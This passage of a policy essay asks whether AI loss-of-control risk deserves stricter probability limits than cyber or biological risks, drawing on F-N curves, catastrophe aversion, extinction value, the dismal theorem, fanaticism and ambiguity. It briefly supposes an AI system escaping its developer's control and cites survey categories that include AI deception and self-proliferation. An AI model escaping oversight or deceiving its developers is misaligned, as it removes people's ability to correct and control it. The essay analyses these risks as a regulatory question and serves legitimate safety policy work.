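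The domains still differ only in degree. A bad enough pandemic could destroy governments and laboratories too, and an engineered pathogen that kept circulating would limit what people could do for decades. Some failures of AI control would also be temporary, such as a system escaping its developer's control for a week before engineers shut it down. If one in 50 such escapes became permanent, a regulator who treated every escape as permanent would overstate the probability of lasting loss of control by a factor of 50.

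Some people would say that human control over the future has a kind of value that can't be measured in deaths. Sunstein discusses a similar view about extinct species, that they are unique and money can't replace them. He thinks it is right to value such things in their own way, but stresses that this doesn't make them infinitely valuable, and that people trade them against other goods all the time. The view doesn't determine how strict a limit should be.

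### Irreversibility under the five tests

A harm's permanence fails the second test because expected harm already includes it. If an estimate leaves out lasting damage, the regulator should correct the estimate.

Quasi-option value passes the second test. It also passes the third for a choice like publishing weights, where it implies a stricter limit and sets a rough maximum on the extra strictness, although good defences can make it favour a looser limit instead. It fails the first test as a reason for treating domains differently, because published weights cannot be recalled in any domain. To pass the fourth, a developer that cites it for loss of control would also have to apply it to publishing models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities, and count the irreversible losses from waiting. On the fifth, the argument dates from 1974, so it was not invented to defend an AI limit, but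 a developer could still choose a convenient amount of extra strictness after seeing its model's test results.

The ability to correct mistakes passes the first test, although the domains differ in degree. It passes the second only where the measure of harm leaves it out, as a count of immediate deaths does. In that case it justifies a limit on loss of control that allows fewer expected deaths than the limits on other domains. How much stricter that limit should be is weakly supported, because the figure of 190 above comes from invented inputs. A developer or regulator would need to defend its own estimate of how much worse later decisions would be, and should include that estimate in the severity of the event rather than in a separate multiplier for irreversibility.

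## Should one event with many deaths count for more than many small ones?

Under the equal-harm rule, a 10% yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 100 people is exactly as bad as a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 1 million. Many people would call the pandemic worse. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call this preference catastrophe aversion in their review *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. Given two risks with the same expected deaths, someone who is catastrophe averse prefers the one whose death toll varies less. Some safety regulators have turned this preference into a formula, so it is easier to quantify than most reasons for unequal standards.

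### Frequency-number curves

Engineers often describe the danger from a chemical plant with a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies by ten. A regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the plant's curve should stay below it.

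TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, explains that a base point and a slope define the line. The base point is the yearly probability allowed for accidents that kill at least one person, and the slope sets how fast the allowed probability falls as accidents get deadlier. With a slope of −1, accidents that are ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Frequency multiplied by deaths stays constant, so the line is neutral about accident size. With a slope of −2, those accidents must be a hundred times as rare, so the line is catastrophe averse.

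Britain's best-known figure pairs one death toll with one frequency. The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes that the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure goes back to the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. The limit is based on this political judgment about one group of plants. HSE warns that it may not be valid for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, and AI models have even less in common with chemical plants.

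HSE's figure is a single point, so it does not determine a slope. If a regulator extended it with a slope of −1, the limit for accidents killing 1,000 or more people would be once in 100,000 years. With a slope of −2, the limit would be once in 2 million years.

The Dutch rule does have a slope. Koessler and colleagues state it in tens of deaths. In single deaths, the limit is one thousandth divided by N², where N is the number of deaths. At 50 deaths this gives 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than HSE's figure. The different uses of the two figures may partly explain the gap. HSE's figure marks the limit of what it will tolerate, and it expects companies to reduce their risks well below that. For chemical plants, the Dutch line is a reference value that local authorities weigh against the benefits of the plant. Britain doesn't apply its figure as a hard ceiling either. According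 to *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, HSE's policy is not to enforce risk reduction where the only concern is the number of people who might die together. Instead, it asks companies to take cheap measures voluntarily.

### Applying the squared rule to AI

Suppose a regulator applies the Dutch slope to the running example, starting from the cyber limit of 10% a year for 100 deaths. The highest annual probability allowed for an event that kills N people is then 10% × (100/N)². For a biological event that kills 1 million people, the limit is 1 in a billion a year. That allows 0.001 expected deaths a year, compared with 10 under the cyber limit, so the strictness ratio is 10,000.

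| Event | Deaths | Highest yearly probability, slope −2 | Strictness ratio, slope −2 | Strictness ratio, slope −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 100 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Biological weapons | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 | 6.3 |
| Loss of control | 8 billion | 1 in 64 quadrillion | 80 million | 38 |

These ratios depend heavily on the slope, and also on the starting point. If the regulator instead started from the equal-harm limit for biological weapons, a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1 million people, the squared rule would permit a thousand cyberattacks a year that each killed 100 people. The same degree of catastrophe aversion can therefore make one domain's limit far stricter or another's absurdly loose, depending on which limit the regulator sets first.

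Nobody could verify that a system meets the squared limit in the bottom row. Suppose an assessor calculates that the chance of losing control of a system is zero and is 99.9999% sure that the calculation is right. Suppose also that the true chance is 1 in a million a year if the calculation is wrong. The overall probability is then 1 in a trillion a year, which is well below the equal-harm limit of 1 in 800 million but 64,000 times the squared limit. No safety analysis of an AI system is likely to justify even that much confidence, so in practice the squared rule would ban any system that could conceivably cause such an event. A regulator that wants such a ban should argue for it openly.

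The table also simplifies by giving each domain one event of a fixed size, while an F-N line covers every event of N or more deaths. Suppose a domain's curve exactly followed a line that started at a 10% yearly chance of 100 or more deaths and extended to the whole world population. With a slope of −2, the domain's expected deaths would be about 20 a year. With a slope of −1, they would be about 190, because each tenfold range of death tolls adds the same amount. So even a slope of −1, which is neutral about size, doesn't cap a domain's total expected deaths at 10 a year.

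F-N lines can also rank risks strangely. A domain whose only possible event kills 100 people, with an annual probability of 11%, would fail the neutral line with 11 expected deaths a year, while the domain with 190 would pass. This happens because following such a line means judging a risk by its worst point relative to the line and ignoring the rest of the curve, as shown in a proof by Evans and Verlander that Rheinberger and Treich report.

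### Theories of shared fate

Deaths that happen together can seem worse or better than the same number of separate deaths. The US President and Vice President fly separately so that one crash can't kill both. But Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, knowing that one is defective but not which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but if they all take the same plane, almost certainly none of them will have to grieve for the others. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together. The President's case is different because the country would lose both its leader and his replacement, a consequence that can be counted separately from the two deaths.

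Catastrophe aversion also conflicts with spreading risk fairly. Suppose one of two people faces a 20% risk of death and the other faces none. Expected deaths are 0.2, and at most one person dies. If a regulator instead gives each of them an independent 10% risk, expected deaths are still 0.2, but there is a 1% chance that both die. Anyone who prefers the equal split accepts a chance of a larger loss in exchange for fairness. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that any way of valuing the number of deaths that favours equal risks must also favour a gamble over a sure loss with the same expected deaths, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

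The proof assumes that people's risks are independent, but in a pandemic they are not. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) extends it to dependent risks and works out when a stronger correlation between two risks makes the total more catastrophic. For AI, fairness may even favour accepting the risk of larger events over that of smaller ones. A pandemic could spread 10 expected deaths a year over everyone on Earth, while attacks on one city's hospitals would concentrate the same number on that city's patients.

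Economists have tried to include attitudes to shared fate in measures of social welfare. A coin toss could decide whether two people both live or both die, or it could decide which one of them dies. Each person has a 50% chance of survival in both cases, and on average one survives, so a planner who only adds up expected lives is indifferent between them.

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, proposed a formula that can break the tie. For two people with welfare u₁ and u₂, each 1 if alive and 0 if dead, it values an outcome at (1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂))/ε, where ε measures aversion to catastrophe. If ε is 0.2, two survivors are worth 1.8, one is worth 1 and none is worth 0. The toss that kills both or neither is therefore worth 0.9 on average, while the toss that kills exactly one is worth 1, so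 the formula favors the certain single death. Marc Fleurbaey's approach favors the other toss. He values each outcome at the level of welfare that would be just as good if both people had it. The toss in which both share the same fate is worth one half on average, but when one person lives and the other dies, the inequality pulls the value below one half.

The theory therefore permits catastrophe aversion but doesn't require it. The preference can lead a planner to choose, on people's behalf, an option that makes each of them more likely to die. With ε at 0.2, the planner would still reject the shared toss for an alternative with a 4% chance of killing both people that otherwise killed exactly one at random. That alternative is worth 0.96, but it raises each person's risk of death from 50% to 52%.

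### What people say they prefer

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers argued that society tolerates everyday hazards but fears large accidents, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that the public appeared to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Surveys mostly contradict that view. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to make choices about other people's lives. Three showed catastrophe aversion, three were mixed, and 13 showed the opposite preference, for fewer but larger events.

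Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent the large accidents. Slovic and colleagues found that more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person than the frequency of accidents that kill 300. Rheinberger asked people to choose between road safety policies and estimated from their answers that the badness of an accident grows with the number of deaths to the power 0.84. By that estimate, an accident that kills six people is about as bad as 4.5 accidents that kill one each.

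The exceptions are weak evidence for catastrophe aversion. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person for certain or expose 100 people to an independent 1% risk each, and 100 of their 118 subjects approved of the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk instead. Hubert and colleagues found strong aversion, but they surveyed only 22 senior French administrators, and some answers may have reflected the administrators' own responsibility for local safety. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion in choices about nuclear power, where public dread may explain it.

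The majority view is not a firm guide either. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% chose to save 200 for certain rather than gamble on saving everyone. When the researchers described the same options in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. All of these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. People may also accept large accidents for poor reasons, such as numbing, where each additional death moves them less than the one before. If numbing explains the answers, they reflect a limit of human feeling rather than a considered view that the thousandth victim matters less than the first.

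Other explanations should be taken more seriously. Keller and Sarin found that people almost always chose the option they considered fairer, which suggests that they dislike singling out victims. Some of Rheinberger's subjects blamed planners for repeated small accidents but considered a rare large one bad luck. That may be a reasonable view of road crashes, but it hardly applies to a company that has estimated the chance of a catastrophe and decided to accept it.

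### Collapsed hospitals, markets and states

The best argument for giving very large events extra weight is that they cause kinds of harm that small ones don't. Sunstein compared three problems with 200 expected deaths each, including a 1 in a million chance that 200 million Americans die. He argued that losing two-thirds of the population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. This is plausible because the survivors would have few doctors, a wrecked economy and perhaps no functioning government.

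These are consequences, so they should be counted in the severity of the event, as overwhelmed hospitals were in the earlier pandemic example. If the collapse of markets and public order raised that pandemic's toll from 1 million deaths to 10 million, the limit would fall tenfold, to 1 in a million a year. That is still 1,000 times higher than the squared rule's limit of 1 in a billion. Counting these consequences would justify the squared rule's limit only if they raised the toll to 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

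The number of deaths is also a poor guide to whether institutions will collapse. A cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals for a month might kill few people on the first day but far more later, while a nerve agent that kills 10,000 people in one city might leave the rest of the country's hospitals working. A formula based on immediate deaths would give the nerve agent much more extra weight. Adding the knock-on deaths to each estimate would show which attack is worse.

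Rheinberger and Treich note that courts and insurers, which normally give companies a reason to prevent accidents, may also collapse in an extreme event. A company also can't pay more in compensation than it owns. This is a good argument for regulating the largest risks in advance instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards, but it doesn't make each death in a large event worse.

Direct estimates of collapse will be crude, and a regulator may suspect that they leave a lot out. It could then account for the missing harm by using a slope slightly steeper than −1. A slope of −1.2 would make the limit for the biological event about six times stricter, which is similar to assuming that each direct death leads to five indirect ones. The regulator should explain that the extra weight represents these indirect deaths, and drop it once the estimate includes them.

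### How much weight is defensible

Catastrophe aversion rests on a difference between risk domains, since biological weapons and loss of control can kill far more people at once than most cyberattacks. It also doesn't double-count deaths, because expected deaths leave out how the deaths are grouped. But it doesn't determine how much stricter the standard should be. Slopes of −1.2 and −2 are both catastrophe-averse, yet they give strictness ratios of 6.3 and 10,000 for the biological event. The ratio can't be taken from the Canvey Island decision, which was about the risk from particular plants, from the surveys, which mostly count against catastrophe aversion, or from Bommier and Zuber's formula, which requires the planner to choose ε.

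A developer would also have to apply the preference to large events in every domain. Under the squared rule, the cyberattack in the earlier example, which kills 500,000 people, could have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 250 million instead of 1 in 100,000, so that domain would be 2,500 times over its limit. A company that cites mass death to defend a strict limit on biological weapons but leaves its cyber limit unchanged has to show that it has ruled out cyberattacks on that scale.

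The preference for counting one event with many deaths more heavily than many small ones is decades older than today's AI models. But a company can still get almost any limit it wants if it waits until it has seen its test results to choose the slope, which sets how quickly the limit tightens as deaths rise. Counting knock-on harm instead gives the company less room to manipulate the limit. This can make the limit on an event's probability several times stricter, while the domain's allowance of expected harm stays the same.

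## Does the lack of an upper bound on harm justify stricter limits for loss of control?

Counting knock-on harm can raise a pandemic's deaths from 1 million to 10 million, but no death toll can exceed the roughly 8 billion people alive. Some philosophers think the harm can be much greater than that, because if everyone died, or if AI systems permanently took control of the future away from people, the world would also lose all the good lives that might have followed. People who worry about loss of control often cite this open-ended harm as a reason to hold loss of control to a stricter limit than cyberattacks or biological weapons.

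### What extinction adds to the death toll

Derek Parfit (1984) compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, although its death toll is only about 1% higher. Survivors of the first war could rebuild over several centuries, but the second would deprive humanity of a future that might have lasted billions of years.

Nick Bostrom (2013) calls threats of this kind "existential risks". They include the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so a permanent loss of human control could qualify even if AI systems killed nobody. Toby Ord (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

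How much worse extinction is than the deaths it causes depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad starts from a model of Ord's in which every century has the same value v and the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Extinction now would also lose the current century, for a total loss of v/r, which is five centuries' worth of value if r is 20% and a thousand if r is 0.1%. So the more dangerous someone thinks the coming centuries are, the less value they should think extinction now would destroy, because something else would probably have ended humanity soon anyway.

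Many people who fear extinction reply that the danger is temporary. New technology has given people the means to destroy themselves, but the risk will fall and stay low if they learn to manage it. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. The table applies his model to the running example, an allowance of 10 lives a year, on the rough assumption that a century is worth 10 billion lives.

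| Risk of extinction per century | Centuries lost if extinction happens now | Highest yearly probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 5 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | about 140 | 1 in 140 billion |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | about 800 | 1 in 800 billion |
| 0.1% forever | 1,000 | 1 in 1 trillion |

The limit was 1 in 800 million when only deaths were counted. Counting the future as well lowers it by a factor of about 6 in the top row and 1,250 in the bottom row.

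Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly, because more powerful technologies will probably follow the ones that make this century dangerous. He also thinks the hope that humanity will grow wiser lacks detail. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Thorstad examines, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, but rogue AI and bioterrorism come mainly from technological progress. Research meant to improve safety can also create danger. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it.

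However, uncertainty about future extinction risk restores much of the future's expected value. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity is either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century and sees a 10% chance that it will stay at 0.1%. Extinction now would then mean losing about 105 centuries on average, 20 times as many as if they were certain of the 20% figure.

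The estimate is even less stable if centuries become more valuable over time. Thorstad considers a case where value grows with the square of the number of centuries. The loss from extinction now would be 225 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and 250 million times if it is 0.2%. Some people also deny that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death. For them, the limit stays at 1 in 800 million unless they value humanity's survival for some other reason.

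### Severity scales with a top band

Every limit in the table allows 10 lives to be lost a year, so every strictness ratio is 1. Tightening a limit again because extinction ends the future would count the same loss twice.

In practice, limits on the worst harms are more likely to be too loose than too strict. Suppose the highest category on a regulator's severity scale is "more than 1,000 deaths", and the regulator allows any event in it a 1% chance per year. That comes to 10 expected deaths a year for an event that kills 1,000 people and 80 million for one that kills everyone, even without counting future generations. The regulator seems to treat all domains alike, but its limit on extinction is 8 million times looser than the equal-harm rule. California's SB-53 has a similar gap, since its definition of a catastrophe covers both an event that kills 60 people and one that kills everyone.

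The remedy is to add higher bands and divide the allowance among them. For example, a regulator could allow 4 expected deaths a year from events that kill up to 1 million people, 3 from those that kill up to 100 million, and 3 from anything larger. Using the highest toll in each band, the yearly probability limits would be 1 in 250,000, 1 in 33 million and 1 in 2.7 billion. Counting the loss of future generations would lower the last limit further.

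A recent expert survey shows how widely harms within the same top level can differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers. They rated only risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level covered more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilizational-scale damage to things like democratic norms.

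Assuming no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave "weapons and cyberattacks" an average 21.0% chance of reaching the top level by late 2030, and "dangerous capabilities", which include deception and self-proliferation, 21.5%. Assuming companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective measures, both averages fell to 12%. The average for AI misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, fell by 8 percentage points to 9%.

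These figures are a poor guide to expected harm. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. SB-53's definition implies an exchange rate of $20 million a person, which makes $100 billion in losses equivalent to 5,000 deaths. The same answer could therefore mean 230 expected deaths a year if the experts had financial losses in mind, 46,000 if they imagined 1 million deaths, or about 370 million if they imagined extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms in one level may not be equivalent, and suggest that "authoritarian lock-in" might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The experts also gave false information a 12.8% chance of reaching the top level, which makes more sense if many of them had money or democratic norms in mind.

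The survey can't show whether experts consider biological weapons worse than cyberattack either, because it puts them in one category. Its panel may also be unusually worried, since some participants nominated themselves and all specialize in AI risk. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, where estimates of its probability by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Even 0.01% implies 80,000 expected deaths by 2030, roughly a thousand times what an allowance of 10 deaths a year would permit. If the lowest estimate is roughly right, the risk is already far above the equal-harm limit, and a limit ten times stricter would make little practical difference.

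### The dismal theorem

All of these calculations assume that expected harm is finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that it may be infinite when people don't know how widely the possible outcomes are spread.

The economist Weitzman asked how much people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. The poorer they might be by then, the more the guarantee is worth, and in his model its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He measured disasters by the fall in the logarithm of consumption, so each one-point increase in disaster size divides consumption by about 2.7.

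If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve of known width, very large disasters are so improbable that the guarantee has a finite value. But people have only a limited number of observations from which to estimate the width, so they can't rule out that the true curve is much wider than they think. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. This means that the probability of a disaster falls much more slowly as its size increases.

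The value of the guarantee rises exponentially with the size of the disaster. Suppose the probability falls with the tenth power of the size, while the value doubles roughly every third of a point. Leaving out constants, a disaster of size 5 contributes 0.002 to the average, one of size 10 contributes 0.05, and one of size 20 contributes 23,000. The contributions keep growing, so the average is infinite. More observations make the probability fall faster, which raises the size at which the growing value outweighs it, but the average stays infinite for any finite number of observations. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem and described it as a general precautionary principle for situations with unlimited downside.

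Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters a great deal, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) wrote that these conditions concern the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The theorem fails, for example, if people have strong enough grounds from the start to think very wide distributions improbable, or if harm has a maximum. Harm of size 20 would reduce consumption to about one 500-millionth of today's level. Nobody could live on that, so harm would be close to its maximum well before that point.

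Weitzman expected this reply and built a maximum into his own model, based on the amount people would pay to reduce their risk of death. He argued that a cap makes the answer finite but not reliable. In one example, society faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If avoiding it is worth 100 times a year's consumption per person, close to common estimates for the value of a single human life, then under his formula people should give up about 33% of their consumption to remove the risk. That share rises to 83% if avoiding the catastrophe is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, and to 98% if it is worth 10,000 times. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its particulars.

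How much the theorem matters for limits on AI depends on what a regulator counts. If only deaths matter, the maximum is about 8 billion, so the theorem gives no reason to set a limit below 1 in 800 million a year. The value of the future has no obvious maximum. If the risk of extinction per century is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20%, the average number of centuries at stake is infinite, because the lowest risks imply enormously long futures.

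Yet the size of the cap hardly matters in this case. If the regulator assumes that humanity can't expect to last more than 1 million centuries, the average is about 61 centuries. If the cap is 1 billion centuries, the average is 96. An infinite average is therefore a reason to try several caps and see how much the limit changes. If it changes a lot, the regulator has to defend the chosen cap in public.

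### Should tiny probabilities dominate?

Without a cap on harm, very improbable disasters can override everything else. Suppose a critic claims that an ordinary AI product has a 1 in a quadrillion chance each year of causing extinction, and that the future is worth 250 million centuries. The expected loss would be 2,500 lives a year, 250 times the allowance, so a regulator would have to ban the product because of a probability that nobody can estimate.

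Philosophers call the view that accepts such conclusions fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any modest good and any tiny probability, there is some good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest good for certain. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) includes disasters too, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

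Fanaticism is hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. The trade seems good, so the person accepts, and the devil keeps offering new tickets, each worth ten times as many years with a probability 0.1% lower. After 50,000 trades, each apparently an improvement, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

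Anyone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the original must either refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas note that the same problem arises with suffering instead of happy years. For AI, similar steps could lead a regulator to accept 1 million certain deaths to avoid a tiny chance of extinction.

One response is to cap how bad an outcome can be. Suppose a regulator counts every extinction as 8 billion deaths, however long humanity would otherwise have lasted. It would then refuse to replace a 1 in a million chance of losing a thousand centuries with a 1.001 in a million chance of losing five centuries, because it treats the two outcomes as equally bad and prefers the lower probability. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of caps on bad outcomes, since additional years of suffering don't seem to matter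 less as they accumulate.

Another response is to ignore very small probabilities, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes. A cutoff of 1 in a million a year would let a regulator ignore a model with a 1 in 2 million chance of causing extinction each year. But 20 such models would together have a 1 in 100,000 chance, or 80,000 expected deaths a year. The regulator could also ignore most breaches of the equal-harm limit on extinction, which is 1 in 800 million.

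Wilkinson concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism, partly because people's intuitions about small probabilities are too poor to count for much against it. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. He also argues that theories which reject fanaticism have stranger consequences, such as making the best choice today depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney takes the middle position that people who doubt fanaticism should allow some of these comparisons to have no definite answer.

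The debate over fanaticism is unresolved, but the wish to avoid fanaticism could justify a strictness ratio below 1 for loss of control, not one above 1. A fanatical regulator counts the full severity of extinction and applies the equal-harm rule. Regulators who want to avoid fanaticism cap the harm or ignore some of the probability, and either choice makes their limit on extinction looser than the rule.

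### Limits on the tail instead of the domain

Catastrophes in domains other than loss of control could also cause extinction. Thorstad reports that people who consider existential risk high attribute most of it to rogue AI and sophisticated bioterrorism. An engineered pathogen that killed everyone would destroy as much future value as an AI takeover that killed everyone. In 2009, Weitzman listed biotechnology, pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen threats whose worst cases might rival catastrophic climate change, and thought each might deserve its own analysis.

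He then compared some of these threats by how much people know about them. Records of past collisions make the risk of a large asteroid easier to estimate, and he thought natural selection made it implausible that genetically modified crops would overrun wild plants. Climate change worried him more because nothing comparable has happened. By that test, loss of control probably has the fattest tail of the three AI domains. Natural outbreaks provide some evidence about pandemics, but not about pathogens designed to be worse. Cyberattacks are common, so there is plenty of data on ordinary losses, and it is harder to see how one could end humanity without triggering some other catastrophe.

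These are differences of degree, and a stricter limit for the whole loss-of-control domain would reflect them poorly. Suppose a regulator makes that limit ten times stricter because loss of control could cause extinction. The permitted yearly probability of an AI system escaping for a week and doing harm equivalent to 100 deaths would then fall from 10% to 1%, even though engineers can end such an escape and it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The limit for an engineered pathogen that could kill everyone would stay the same.

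A better rule could directly limit the yearly probability that AI contributes to extinction or a permanent loss of human control, with one maximum covering every route. If the regulator set aside 10 expected deaths a year for such outcomes and counted five centuries of future lives, the maximum would be 1 in 5 billion. Loss of control would probably take up most of this allowance, so a developer might have to do much more to reduce that risk than the risk from biological weapons. That difference would come from the estimated probabilities, and it would shrink if new evidence made an extinction-level pandemic look more likely.

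The open-ended harm of extinction therefore only partly passes the first test, because at least two domains share it. It fails the second test once a regulator counts the full severity of extinction, because expected harm then includes the lost future.

On the third test, the argument clearly supports a much lower permitted probability, but it gives little indication of how much lower. The value at stake ranges from 5 to 250 million times that of the present century, depending on assumptions that nobody can check. A developer could therefore defend almost any limit within that range.

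To pass the fourth test, a developer would also have to count the lost future when assessing pandemics and the benefits of AI. Some people argue that advanced AI could end the time of perils by helping to manage other existential risks. If they are right, delaying AI also puts future centuries at risk, and anyone who counts those centuries on only one side of the argument, whether for a strict limit or a loose one, is rationalizing.

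The argument does well on the fifth test, since Parfit made it in 1984 and Weitzman included runaway computers in 2009, long before any developer had a limit to defend. But the number of future centuries counted in any actual limit is a recent choice, and a regulator should set that number before seeing which models the limit would stop.

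## Should risks with unknown probabilities face stricter limits?

Nobody knows how likely a loss of control over AI is, or how bad it could be. Even forecasting tournaments' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 differ 35-fold. Economists call it ambiguity when people are uncertain about the odds as well as the outcome. Many people dislike ambiguity, and some conclude that a risk with unknown odds deserves a stricter limit than one with known odds and the same expected harm.

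### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that many reasonable people make but no set of probabilities can explain. In a version on EconPort, an economics teaching site, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Players win $100 if they bet on the colour that is drawn. Many would rather bet on red than on black because they know a third of the balls are red, while there may be no black ones.

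Now suppose a yellow ball also wins, whichever bet a player makes. Many people then prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. Their first choice implies that red is more likely than black, but their second implies the opposite. Under the statistician Leonard Savage's standard theory, adding yellow should not change anyone's choice, because it adds the same prize to both bets.

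Ellsberg considered this behaviour deliberate and orderly. People in such situations act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they don't expect it to happen.

### Two rules for unknown odds

*Maxmin expected utility* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) turned this caution into a formal rule. A person calculates each option's expected value under every probability they can't rule out, then judges the option by its lowest value. In the urn, a bet on red is worth $33 whatever the proportions are. A bet on black could be worth anything from $0 to $67, so it counts as $0. If yellow also wins, "red or yellow" counts as $33 and "black or yellow" as $67, so the rule matches both common choices.

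Maxmin does not account for how plausible each probability is. In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a smooth model in which people weight the probabilities by plausibility. To apply it to losses, a regulator calculates the expected loss under each probability and transforms these losses with a curve that gives large ones extra weight, for example by squaring them. The regulator then averages the results, weighted by plausibility, and converts the average back into the original unit.

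Suppose an engineered pathogen would kill 1 million people, and its yearly probability is either 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, so expected harm is either 1 or 100 deaths a year. If the two estimates are equally likely, the mean is 50.5 deaths. A regulator using maxmin would take the higher figure, 100. A regulator who squares the two figures, averages them and takes the square root would get about 71.

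The maxmin regulator would demand a tenfold cut in the risk to bring its count down to the allowance of 10 deaths. If safeguards reduce both estimates in proportion, the mean falls to about 5 deaths, half what the equal-harm rule allows, so the strictness ratio is about 2. Squaring gives a ratio of 1.4. With two equally likely estimates, the ratio can't exceed 2, because the mean is always at least half the higher estimate.

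The ratio can be much larger if the high estimate is implausible. The table compares the two cases.

| Rule | Deaths counted, high estimate 50% likely | Strictness ratio | Deaths counted, high estimate 1% likely | Strictness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Smooth, squared losses | 71 | 1.4 | 10 | 5 |
| Maxmin | 100 | 2 | 100 | 50 |

In the last column, the maxmin ratio of 50 comes from an estimate the regulator is 99% sure is wrong. Under the maxmin rule, whoever decides which estimates are too implausible to include also decides the limit. The smooth rule is less sensitive to that decision, but the regulator still has to choose the curve.

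Ambiguity often seems to justify more caution than this because people average badly. An assessor choosing a value between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 might settle on the geometric midpoint, 1 in 100,000. That gives 10 expected deaths, which equals the allowance. The true mean is 50.5 deaths, about five times higher, and 50 of those come from the high estimate. The equal-harm rule already requires using the true mean, which tightens the safeguards about fivefold. Ambiguity aversion then adds a factor of 2 at most. The dismal theorem was an extreme case of the same effect, in which uncertainty about the odds made the mean infinite.

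### How much evidence each domain has

The argument supports different limits for different domains only if the odds are more ambiguous in some than in others. Anterola and colleagues found large differences when they tried to derive common thresholds for cyberattack, biological weapons and automated AI research.

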